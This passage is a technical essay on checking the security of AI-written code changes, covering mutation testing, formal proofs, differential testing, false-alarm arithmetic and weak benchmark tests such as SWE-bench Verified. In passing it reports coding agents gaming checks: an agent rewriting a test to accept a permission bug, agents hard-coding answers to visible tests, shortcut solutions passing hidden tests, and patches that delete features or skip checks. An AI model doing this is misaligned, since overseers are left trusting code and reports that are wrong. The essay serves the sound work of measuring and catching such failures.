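| skip the check for absolute paths | catch it | misses it |
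| stop resolving symbolic links | miss it | misses it |

Each set of tests catches two of the four faults, and together they catch three. The property test misses the last two faults because it doesn't test absolute paths or symbolic links.

With more faults, the tester can calculate a detection rate for each class. Suppose a suite faces 20 planted faults in each of three classes:

| Class | Caught | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
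|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Injection | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Access control | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |

The combined rate is 33 of 60, or 55%, which doesn't describe any of the three classes and depends on the mix of faults. If the tester added 40 more memory faults and the suite caught 36 of them, the combined rate would rise to 69%, although the tests would be no better at detecting access-control flaws. A report should give the rate for each class. The intervals are wide because 20 faults is a small sample, and they are valid only if the planted faults resemble the ones programmers and agents introduce.

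Some planted changes are not faults. For example, swapping the two paths inside `commonpath([ROOT, path])` doesn't change the result, so no test could catch it, and counting it would unfairly lower the suite's score. The tester should also run the suite on the unmodified program, because a suite that fails there would appear to catch every planted fault.

*Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026) describes a strict procedure for planting security faults in hardware designs. The researchers wrote four security mutants for each task before any AI model wrote tests for it. Each mutant had to compile, keep the same interface, provably differ from the original and the other three mutants, and come with a valid input that exposed the difference. All 124 mutants in the final set met these conditions. A software team may not be able to prove that two versions differ, but it can require a working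 attack for every planted fault.

The choice of mutants affects what a mutation score measures. *HardSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of security tasks in C and the hardware language Verilog, checked its tests by planting five faults per task and reported an average mutation score of 70.2%. The faults were general, such as a swapped operator or a reversed condition, and a functional test could catch many of them. The benchmark also dropped tasks that scored below 50%, which raised the average. The score shows that the tests can detect changes to the code, but it is not a detection rate for lost security protections.

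Language models can write less obvious faults. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model gets a correct program, and in one setting its tests too, and must write a version that passes those tests but fails a larger hidden set. Such faults closely resemble safety regressions in AI-written code, and a security team could use real attacks as the hidden set. A tester can also plant faults where a program refuses something, as *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) does with a program that verifies evidence files. The tester can list every refusal in the code, disable one at a time and see whether any test fails.

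### Static analysis, model review and formal proof

Static analysers can examine code that no test runs, and they suit flaws with a recognisable form, such as the use of a banned algorithm. They do less well when safety depends on how parts of a program interact. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* cites a study by Lipp and colleagues in which leading analysers for C missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a survey of 55 studies, notes that sorting through the warnings can take developers more time than the defects are worth. For a single code change, a team can reduce this work by reading only the warnings that the old version didn't have.

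Planted faults can also measure these tools. *MuSe* (2026) planted six kinds of vulnerability in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and ran the analyser Slither on them. Slither caught 81% of one kind, repeated outside calls in a loop. Of the 384 planted faults checked, 20 had not produced the intended vulnerability, so even automatic planting needs a check by hand.

Language models can review code without a rule for each flaw, and they now find many vulnerabilities. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026, according to its public dashboard, and outside security firms helped validate the findings. But nobody knows how many flaws remained in those projects, so the detection rate is unknown. A team can estimate a model's detection rate by having it review code with planted faults. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from category.xyz,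 reports that formal proof of critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

A formal proof covers every input that meets its conditions, which testing can't do. Someone states a requirement mathematically, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step of an argument that the code satisfies it. Writing such a proof used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

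The work began with existing fuzz tests for these libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such tests that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

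Of the vulnerability classes in the table, these proofs mainly address memory errors. A library could satisfy all the proofs and still print a password or open a forbidden file. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, so they don't address race conditions. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, and only to the parts of each library that the fuzz tests use.

Proofs can cover other vulnerability classes if someone states the requirement. In August 2026, the verification company Proofcraft completed a proof that, under a published list of assumptions, the seL4 operating system kernel on 64-bit Arm processors prevents programs from learning information without authorisation.

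Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved that the compiled code of the main library in the messaging app Signal protects users' keys and confirms who they are talking to. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, reports that the method also identified known vulnerabilities in older versions, which could not pass the proof. A team could therefore use proofs to detect lost protections. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what the work left out, including group chats, key generation, and side-channel attacks, which include timing leaks.

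Errors can also occur in the software that proved code runs on. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime.

The requirement may also be wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but the file server example supports their argument. A model could correctly prove that every path the refactored server opens begins with `/srv/files`, and the server would still serve a request for `../files-private/x`.

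## Running the checks on a single code change

No single method detects every class of vulnerability, so a tester deciding whether to approve a change needs to run several checks in a sensible order. Fast checks whose failures are easy to interpret should come first, because a change that fails them can go straight back to the agent. This reserves the slower checks and people's time for changes that pass.

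| Step | What decides the budget | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | how long the suite takes | at a real failure, or when all tests pass and the tester knows which changed lines they never run |
| Fuzzing with sanitizers | whether the code manages memory directly and handles outsiders' data | when a fixed time passes without a crash and the fuzzer has stopped reaching new code |
| Old version against new | how many groups of differences people can examine | when every group has an explanation |
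| Properties and relations | how much harm a breach would do | when the tests catch planted faults and a full run on the new code passes |
| Human review | how much expert time the team has | when the reviewer has settled every open question |

### Working through the steps

The tester should first run the old version's test files on the new code, so that the agent's edits to the tests can't affect the result. A pass means little if the tests never run the changed lines. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured how many changed lines existing tests ran in accepted changes by five coding agents. The tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects but only 27.0% in Python projects, and they ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of the Python changes.

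Lines that raise an error were among the least tested. Tests never ran 82.3% of them in Python or 67.5% in Java, even counting the agents' own tests. Programs often refuse a dangerous request by raising an error, as `serve` does, so many of these lines may be protections. A coverage tool can list the lines that no test ran, and the later steps should concentrate on them. The file server's three tests run every line of `serve` and still miss the regression, so the later steps are needed even when coverage is full.

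For C and C++ code, the tester next runs a fuzzer with sanitizers, because a memory error needs little interpretation. The tester can skip this step for the Python file server.

The tester next compares the old and new versions. ORION, which Fu and colleagues built for this, takes about 15 minutes per change, so it is suited to running in the background. If a change produces too many groups of differences to examine, the tester can ask the agent to submit the refactoring separately from any new feature. The refactoring alone should produce no differences.

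Properties and relations take longer to write, so the tester should limit them to the security boundaries that the change touches. A security boundary is a place where the code decides what to allow, such as where it opens a file, builds a query or checks a user's rights. Each boundary needs at least one property, and any that handles a secret also needs a relation between two runs.

Testers can use a model to predict what might go wrong at these boundaries. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a change, lists mistakes the programmer could have made, and adds each one to a copy of the old version. It then writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the faulty copies, and runs them on the real change. For 7.9% of changes, at least one test passed on the old version and failed on the new one, compared with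 3.6% for tests written without knowledge of the change. Many of these failures reflected intended changes, so the figures measure how often the tests found a difference, not necessarily a bug.

Meta applies this only to changes that a separate model rates as high risk, and runs it overnight on spare computers. Other teams can also decide how much testing to run based on risk. A change to a login page warrants hours of testing, while a change to a button's colour may need only the existing tests.

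Human review comes last because it is the hardest step to scale and the earlier steps give the reviewer something specific to judge. *P2Patch* (2026) has two people review each security repair after it passes the automatic checks. They look for unintended changes in function, weakened security logic, altered build settings, deleted or bypassed tests, and new risks.

For the file server, the existing tests pass and the comparison produces one group of seven names. The reviewer then only needs to decide whether the server should now return `../files-private/report.txt`, which it used to refuse. After the agent corrects the check, the tester should start again from the first step, because the correction may contain a new mistake.

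### PatchBench: what each check adds

The best measurements of these checks come from repairs to known vulnerabilities. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 vulnerabilities to repair in 32 C and C++ projects. For each vulnerability, the agent received the code, a sanitizer's crash report and one attack input, which it could rerun to check its repair.

Many vulnerabilities are public, so an agent may remember the official fix. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' own. Shen and colleagues therefore moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. Close matches then almost disappeared. They also chose flaws whose cause was outside the functions listed in the crash report. Agents had to trace each flaw back to its cause, so their success rates are probably lower than they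 would be for typical vulnerabilities.

Two kinds of fuzzing, each run for ten minutes, generated more inputs to test the patches. Directed fuzzing started from the original attack, followed the same path through the program and then branched off. Undirected fuzzing explored the program more widely. Directed fuzzing produced a median of 33 new attack inputs per vulnerability, compared with four from undirected fuzzing. A tester with only a few minutes should therefore spend most of them on directed fuzzing.

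Shen and colleagues ran every input on the vulnerable program and on a reference version, whose repair they had checked by hand. They sorted the inputs into two groups:

- **Crashing inputs** trigger the flaw in the vulnerable program but do no harm to the reference version.
- **Benign inputs** cause no sanitizer error in either program.

An agent's patch had to handle every crashing input without a sanitizer error. On the benign inputs, it had to avoid new errors and produce the same output as the reference version, including any decoded values or files it wrote. It also had to pass every project unit test that the reference version passed. The table shows the share of the 213 tasks on which the agents passed each check. The figure for crashing inputs is the average of the 11 agents' results.

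| Check | Average of 11 agents | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack no longer works | 83.1% | 97.2% |
| No crashing input works | 65.9% | 81.7% |
| No sanitizer error on benign inputs | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| Project's unit tests pass | 79.9% | 89.7% |
| Output matches the reference version | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Everything | 45.3% | 59.2% |

A team that only replayed the original attack would have accepted 83.1% of the patches, and nearly half of those would have failed another check. Trying related attacks exposed many bad patches, as did running the ordinary unit tests. Looking for new memory errors on benign inputs exposed few, because most of the damage was wrong results.

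A patch that fails one check often fails another. When Shen and colleagues removed only the output comparison, the share of accepted patches rose by 8.1 percentage points, to about 53%. They examined the 18 Codex patches that only this comparison had rejected and found that none had properly fixed the vulnerability. Comparing ordinary output can therefore reveal a failed security repair even when every known attack has stopped working.

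The bad patches followed four patterns:

| What the agent did | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Added a check where the crash occurred | In the chemistry library rdkit, it enlarged one buffer, but the same bad values could overflow others. | other crashing inputs |
| Changed later code and left the cause | In assimp, which loads 3D models, it stopped an overflow but changed the number of faces in the model. | output comparison or unit tests |
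| Deleted the feature | In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, it removed the code that extracts details of encrypted connections. | benign inputs that use the feature |
| Refused too much | It added a check that blocked the attack along with valid inputs. | benign inputs near the attack |

The first pattern was the most common, accounting for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original attack but failed another check.

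An example from the older benchmark combines the first two patterns. The compiler for mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby, turns a program into simple instructions that a virtual machine carries out. If a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler must pack them into an array, which the virtual machine then reads. In one kind of assignment, two extra values count towards the total, so packing should begin at 13 ordinary arguments, but the compiler began at 14. With exactly 13, it left the arguments unpacked, and the virtual machine treated the first one as an array and read memory outside its bounds.

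The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first argument was an array. This stopped the reported attack, but a similar assignment elsewhere could still read out of bounds. If the first argument was an array, it passed the check, and the virtual machine treated its contents as the whole argument list. The program then produced a wrong result without crashing.

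Even the full set of checks let some bad patches through. A manual review found that 7.1% of the accepted Codex patches and 6.8% of those from the repair system Atlantis left the cause partly unfixed. None of the generated inputs reached the remaining problem.

Raising the spending limit per task helped the agents little. Codex succeeded on 59.2% of tasks with a $5 limit and 61.5% with a $15 limit, but did not improve with higher limits. If an agent's repair keeps failing, a person should look at the cause before paying for many more attempts.

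### When there is no repaired reference

A team repairing its own code has no reference version to compare against, because it is still trying to produce the correct repair. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one. This still exposes deleted features and checks that reject valid inputs, as long as the old program handled those inputs correctly.

Comparing a program's results before and after a patch can mislead when the old program was already giving wrong results. In mruby, the vulnerable version and the agent's patch both mishandle an assignment whose first argument is an array, so comparing them shows no difference. The developers' correct repair changes the result, so the comparison would flag it. The standard implementation of Ruby would be a better reference, if the tester uses only features that both implementations support.

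Crashes also become harder to interpret without a reference version. The tester can still fuzz around the original attack and require the patch to stop every crash, but some crashes may come from unrelated bugs, so somebody has to work out which ones the patch should have fixed.

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2026), a study of a competition in which AI systems found and repaired vulnerabilities, reports that 20 of 53 patches by Claude Code passed all the automatic checks but were found to be wrong on manual review. The more accurate competition systems tried several attack inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the patch. One system fuzzed each patch for five minutes and submitted no wrong ones, though it may also have had easier vulnerabilities to repair.

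Another approach is to attack the patch. In *P2Patch*, an AI agent looks for a way around each patch, and every successful attack becomes a test that later patches must pass. The process runs for at most four rounds, which limits the work involved, but reaching that limit without a successful attack does not prove that the patch is safe.

People still have to examine the repairs that matter most. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for the number of vulnerabilities awaiting repair. The reviewer's main task is to explain how the bad value or state first arose and check that the patch prevents it. For mruby, the reviewer would trace the crash in the virtual machine back to the compiler.

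### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

Agents often submit tests with their code, but the same misunderstanding can affect both, as happened when the proposed property repeated the file server's faulty path check.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five models on short Python tasks. They collected programs that ran but gave wrong results, favouring faults that few existing tests could expose. The models' tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model continued the conversation in which the faulty code had appeared, and about 25% when it started a new conversation with only the task description.

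Giving the model the description along with the code hardly helped, which suggests that it relied mostly on the code. Asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests did not close the gap. The models were small or fairly old, and the faults weren't specifically about security, so the rates may differ for current agents and security faults. Even the better rate is low, and a description that never mentions security would do little to help the model test for missing protections.

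The number of tests and the amount of code they ran didn't explain the difference. Tests written after the code often triggered the faulty behaviour but listed the wrong result as the expected one. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) describes the same problem in tests generated from buggy code. A tester can still use such tests by discarding their expected results and running their inputs on the old and new versions.

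Tests written separately can be wrong too. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found that many model-written tests expected the wrong result from the code they tested. New tests, like properties, should therefore be run on the old version of the code first.

An agent can also weaken an existing test, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it rewrote one to accept a permission bug. This doesn't seem to be typical of agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 114,134 accepted changes to Java projects and finds that the odds of deleting a test were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had helped. Changes made with an agent also modified existing tests less often and added new ones more often. But developers had worked on these changes too and may have corrected the agents' mistakes. Since one deleted assertion can hide a regression, a person should examine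 every assertion that a change removes or loosens, whoever made the change.

The simplest way to get more independent tests is to have a model write them in a new session, from the requirements and without the new code. Using a different model should help further. In the study by Bai and colleagues, 107 of the 170 insecure patches came from tasks on which at least three of the seven agent tools left the same class of flaw. All the tools ran on one model and had similar prompts, so the model or the prompts could explain the overlap. Either way, a second tool that uses the same model is not an independent check.

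Some tests should also stay hidden from the agent that writes the code. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that some agents stored the answers to visible tests in a table instead of building the feature. Hidden tests can expose this, but they miss some shortcuts. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Claude Code with Sonnet 4 passed both the visible and the hidden tests in three cases without solving the general problem.

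Hiding every test can make the agent perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did four to five percentage points better when they could see the tests from earlier requests. The tests showed them which behaviour they had to preserve and which names and conventions the next task relied on. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent the functional tests and hide most of the security tests.

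A hidden test is much less useful once the agent learns which input failed. Generating inputs reduces this problem because the tester can reveal one failing input and then try thousands of new ones on the corrected code.

### How many alarms to expect

Unsafe changes are usually rare, so even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a team tests 1,000 changes, of which 2% are unsafe, with a check that catches 60% of the unsafe changes and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. On average, the check will flag 12 unsafe changes and 49 safe ones.

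| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Safe changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All changes | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 61 alarms, or about 20%, point to an unsafe change. In general, if *p* is the share of changes that are unsafe, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

**share of alarms that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)**

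Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% would increase this share from 20% to 27%. Halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 33%, but the check would still miss eight unsafe changes.

Results at Meta were similar to those in the example. Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 suspicious differences, and eight (19.5%) were real problems, including four that would have caused serious failures. Automatic filters had already cut the cases people needed to review by about 70%, so the share of true alarms would have been much lower without them.

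The engineers accepted this many false alarms because each took only a few minutes to dismiss. Becker and colleagues described the change in behaviour to them and asked whether it was expected, instead of sending them a failing test to debug. The 49 false alarms in the example would take about four hours at five minutes each, but more than a working week at an hour each. If a change affects who may access something, the reviewer should also ask whether the new behaviour is safe, since even an intended change can be unsafe, as when the GnuTLS developers removed their checks.

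The share of unsafe changes varies greatly with the kind of work. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw fully and 5% adding a new one. The share may be much higher for AI-written patches for complex, new vulnerabilities. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), when the models had partly incorrect information, only 26% of their patches fixed the flaw without a security regression or an unwanted change to the application. This is one company's research, and the results varied widely between projects.

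The next table uses the same detection and false alarm rates for all three cases. For the patches, "unsafe" includes every kind of defect the two sources counted.

| Unsafe share of changes | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Share of alarms that are true | Unsafe share of changes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 12% | 72 | 44 | 62% | 5.4% |
| 74% | 444 | 13 | 97% | 55% |

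When 74% of patches are defective, nearly every flagged patch is defective, but so are more than half of the patches that pass. An expert should therefore review every AI-written fix for a difficult vulnerability, including those that pass. For routine changes, the team can save expert time by reviewing only the flagged ones and a small sample of the rest.

Running several checks also increases the number of false alarms. If three checks each had the rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, together they would flag about 19 of the 20 unsafe changes and 140 of the 980 safe ones. Real checks often make mistakes on the same changes, so they would flag fewer of both.

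A team can keep the checks on a code change manageable by letting only the most reliable ones block it. One such check, for a pure refactor, is whether the new version accepts any request that the old version refused. Alarms from other checks can go to the reviewer as questions, starting with those about access to data.

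## What stronger tests reveal about benchmark scores

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks on which a model's code passes a fixed set of tests. Weak tests inflate this score. In PatchBench, for example, nearly twice as many repairs would have passed if the only check had been a replay of the original attack, rather than the full set of checks. Weak tests can also rank models incorrectly, because a test suite may catch most flaws of one kind but miss most flaws of another.

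### From the measured rate to the true rate

Suppose a model writes unsafe code on a share *t* of tasks, and the tests have detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*. The tests flag a share *d* of the unsafe programs, which adds *dt* to the measured rate. They also flag a share *f* of the safe programs, which adds *f*(1 − *t*). The measured rate, *m*, is therefore:

**m = dt + f(1 − t)**

Solving for *t* gives the true rate:

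**t = (m − f) / (d − f)**

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes *d* is greater than *f*, meaning that the tests do better than guessing.

In a hypothetical case with no false alarms, Model A is unsafe on 30% of tasks, and all its flaws are memory errors, which the tests catch 90% of the time. Model B is unsafe on 40% of tasks, and all its flaws concern access control, which the tests catch 15% of the time.

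| Model | True rate | Detection rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| B | 40% | 15% | 6% |

Model B is less safe than model A, but its measured rate is less than a quarter of model A's. Real models write a mixture of flaws, so the distortion will usually be smaller.

If the tests had the same *d* and *f* for both models, the order would be right. Subtracting one model's measured rate from the other's gives:

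**m₁ − m₂ = (d − f)(t₁ − t₂)**

If the tests had the same error rates for both models, the measured difference between the models would shrink but keep its sign. The order can reverse only if the error rates differ, for example because the models tend to make different kinds of mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the language model grading them errs equally often on all of them.

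A tester who estimated these detection rates from 20 planted faults per class, as in the earlier example, would get 95% intervals of 70% to 97% and 5% to 36%. Dividing the measured rates by these limits puts model A's true rate between 28% and 39%, and model B's between 17% and 100%. This evidence is too weak to show which model is safer, so it doesn't justify calling model B safer.

Even a few false alarms can change the estimated true rate. If the tests also flagged 5% of safe programs, model B's measured 6% would imply a true rate of (6 − 5) / (15 − 5), or 10%, instead of 40%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable when the detection rate *d* is close to the false alarm rate *f*. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that even a measured rate near zero isn't reassuring if the tests miss most flaws.

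*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes an interactive test of language models in which an automatic scorer found a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions. Correcting each condition for the scorer's errors reduced the difference to 3.2 points. The interval around that estimate was wide, from −14.6 to +19.7, because the error rates were estimated from only 48 cases per condition. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the usual error bars on a benchmark score are calculated as if the scorer were always right.

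### Wrong solutions that pass

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real issues, such as bug reports, in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code and writes a patch, which the benchmark checks by running tests from the developers' fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 software developers. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

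*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined the passing patches of three agent tools. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with their fix. Running each project's full test suite rejected 7.8% of the passing patches.

To find mistakes that even the full test suites missed, they built PatchDiff, a form of differential testing that uses the developers' fix as the reference version:

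1. PatchDiff traces how the project's tests reach the changed code and selects up to ten functions to test.
2. For each function, GPT-4o-mini reads both patches and writes tests meant to pass on one and fail on the other.
3. If the tests don't separate the patches and some fail on both, the model gets two chances to repair them.
4. PatchDiff runs each successful test 20 times on both patches. It keeps the test only if it passes every time on one patch and fails at least once on the other.

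PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 by hand.

| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. For example, the mathematics library SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. An agent fixed this by skipping the check in that mode, so SymPy accepted imaginary coordinates too. The developers corrected the check instead. This bug didn't affect security, but an agent that skipped a permission check to stop it from blocking authorized users would cause a safety regression in the same way.

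From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points (the paper gives both 6.2 and 6.4). The estimate counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong; if all of them were, the share would be about 31%. Examining more patches would not narrow this range much, because it was often unclear from the issues which behaviour the developers wanted.

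Later studies searched harder and rejected more patches:

| Study | Solutions audited | Passing solutions rejected | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | three tools on SWE-bench Verified | about 11% (estimate) | about 6 points lower |
| SWE-ABS | top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% | top agent falls from 78.8% to 62.2% |
| TestJack | six models on five benchmarks | 34.4% | overall rate falls from 50.6% to 33.2% |

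In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. They first had a model write tests for code that was near the change but that the existing tests never ran. They then had it write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject those. In one task, an agent had to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The original test tried only a password stored as text, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

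The agent that had ranked first fell to fifth place under the stronger tests. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), changed 24.4% of the rankings on SWE-bench Verified by adding a smaller number of tests and correcting the program that reads the test results. Yu and colleagues could also strengthen a similar share of tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which agents scored much lower, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

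*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to examine each passing solution and write tests for requirements the solution might violate. One task required a compressed snapshot, but the benchmark's test checked only that the snapshot was shorter than another file. An agent's solution passed by cutting off the end of the compressed data whenever it was too long, which made the result impossible to decompress.

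The rising percentages don't show that agents are getting worse, because the three studies used different agents, tasks and methods.

### Correct solutions that fail

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks:

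| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions |
| The tests check for features the task didn't request | 18.8% | they cover three bugs, but the task describes one |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

The second reason is that models had seen the tasks during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Another task required an option called `edit_only` but never named it. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from a later release of Django.

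The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks would be flawed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, or 25 failures. The model must therefore have passed at least 57 of the flawed tasks by guessing or remembering the unstated details.

*Vibe Coding* attributes the gap between this score and the same model's 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro to inflation. Inflation probably explains some of the gap, but SWE-bench Pro also has harder tasks, so the gap doesn't show how much the score is inflated. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it found less evidence of memorised solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* earlier estimated that 5–10% of the older benchmark's tasks contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

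Tests that accept wrong solutions raise a score, and tests that reject correct ones lower it. A benchmark can contain both, and their effects don't necessarily cancel out. PatchDiff examined only solutions that passed, so it couldn't find correct solutions that the tests had rejected. OpenAI started from tasks that a model had failed, so its audit was unlikely to find wrong solutions that passed. To estimate both error rates, an auditor needs random samples of both passing and failing solutions.

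### Checking a security benchmark's tests

In SecProbe, Luo and colleagues gave agents small software projects containing several vulnerabilities, without saying where they were. An agent had to find and repair all of them while keeping the program working. The best combination of model and agent tool succeeded in 28.33% of its attempts.

Experts judged eight of 100 passing repairs incomplete, but they may have missed others because they reviewed only the repairs on which two ratings by a model disagreed strongly. In the failed repairs, the agent often protected some of the affected functions and overlooked others. Tests can miss the same problem in a passing repair if they never attack the unprotected function.

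*Last Secure Code Benchmark* checked its tests before using them on any agent. It took vulnerabilities from an existing collection, but many of the security tests supplied with them searched the source code for particular words instead of running an attack. One set of tests passed after someone added a single comment to the vulnerable program. Security experts therefore rewrote the tests for every vulnerability taken from that collection, and the researchers ran the new tests on several prepared candidates.

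The reference candidate contained the official fix and had to pass both the functional and security tests. The unchanged candidate left the removed code missing and had to fail both. The comment-only candidate was the vulnerable program with the fix pasted in as comments, which didn't change its behavior, so it had to fail the security tests. The researchers also ran the original vulnerable program, which had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests.

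The unchanged candidate exposed a problem in eight of 762 tasks. In most of these, the service couldn't start without the missing code, so it passed the security tests because no attack could succeed. The researchers dropped the affected vulnerabilities. They also counted any test that couldn't run as a failure, and sent both kinds of test through the same entry point so an agent couldn't block the attacks by switching off the feature.

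A tester can apply the same checks to the tests for the file server:

| Candidate | Functional tests | Security tests | A different result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old server | pass | pass | the tests reject a safe program |
| The refactored server | pass | fail | the security tests miss the flaw |
| The refactored server with the `commonpath` check in a comment | pass | fail | the security tests read the text of the code |
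| No `serve` function | fail | fail | the tests reward a program that does nothing |
| A safe server that uses `is_relative_to` instead of `commonpath` | pass | pass | the tests demand one particular solution |

The project's three existing tests would fail this exercise in the second row, since the refactored server passes them all.

The benchmark's own checks do not include the one in the last row, but the agents' results provide some of the same evidence. In the libheif task, for example, five models handled the empty list of image references in different ways, and all five passed. But for tasks that no model has solved, the official fix is the only code known to pass, so an overly strict test could go unnoticed.

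Passing these checks shows that the tests can distinguish one vulnerable program from one safe program. It doesn't give a detection rate, because an agent may introduce a different version of the flaw. SecProbe goes further by planting additional faults in each reference solution and requiring its tests to detect every one.

### Requirements that the task never stated

OpenAI counted tests as flawed when they checked for something the task hadn't mentioned. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* includes such tests deliberately. In the LocalAI task, all six agents failed because they let the server read any file, which the specification had not ruled out. A critic could say that the agents did what the specification asked and failed only because they didn't guess an unstated requirement.

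This criticism is weaker for security than for ordinary features, because users can ask for a feature they miss but may not notice a missing protection until somebody attacks the program. Hardly anyone who runs LocalAI would want strangers to read `/etc/passwd`, whether or not the specification forbids it. Reviewers had also checked that every statement in the specification was true of both the vulnerable and the fixed code, so it allowed the safe solution.

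The criticism is stronger when reasonable developers could choose different policies. One team might let users load models from a shared folder, while another might allow only the models directory. If a test enforces one of these choices, the task should state which one.

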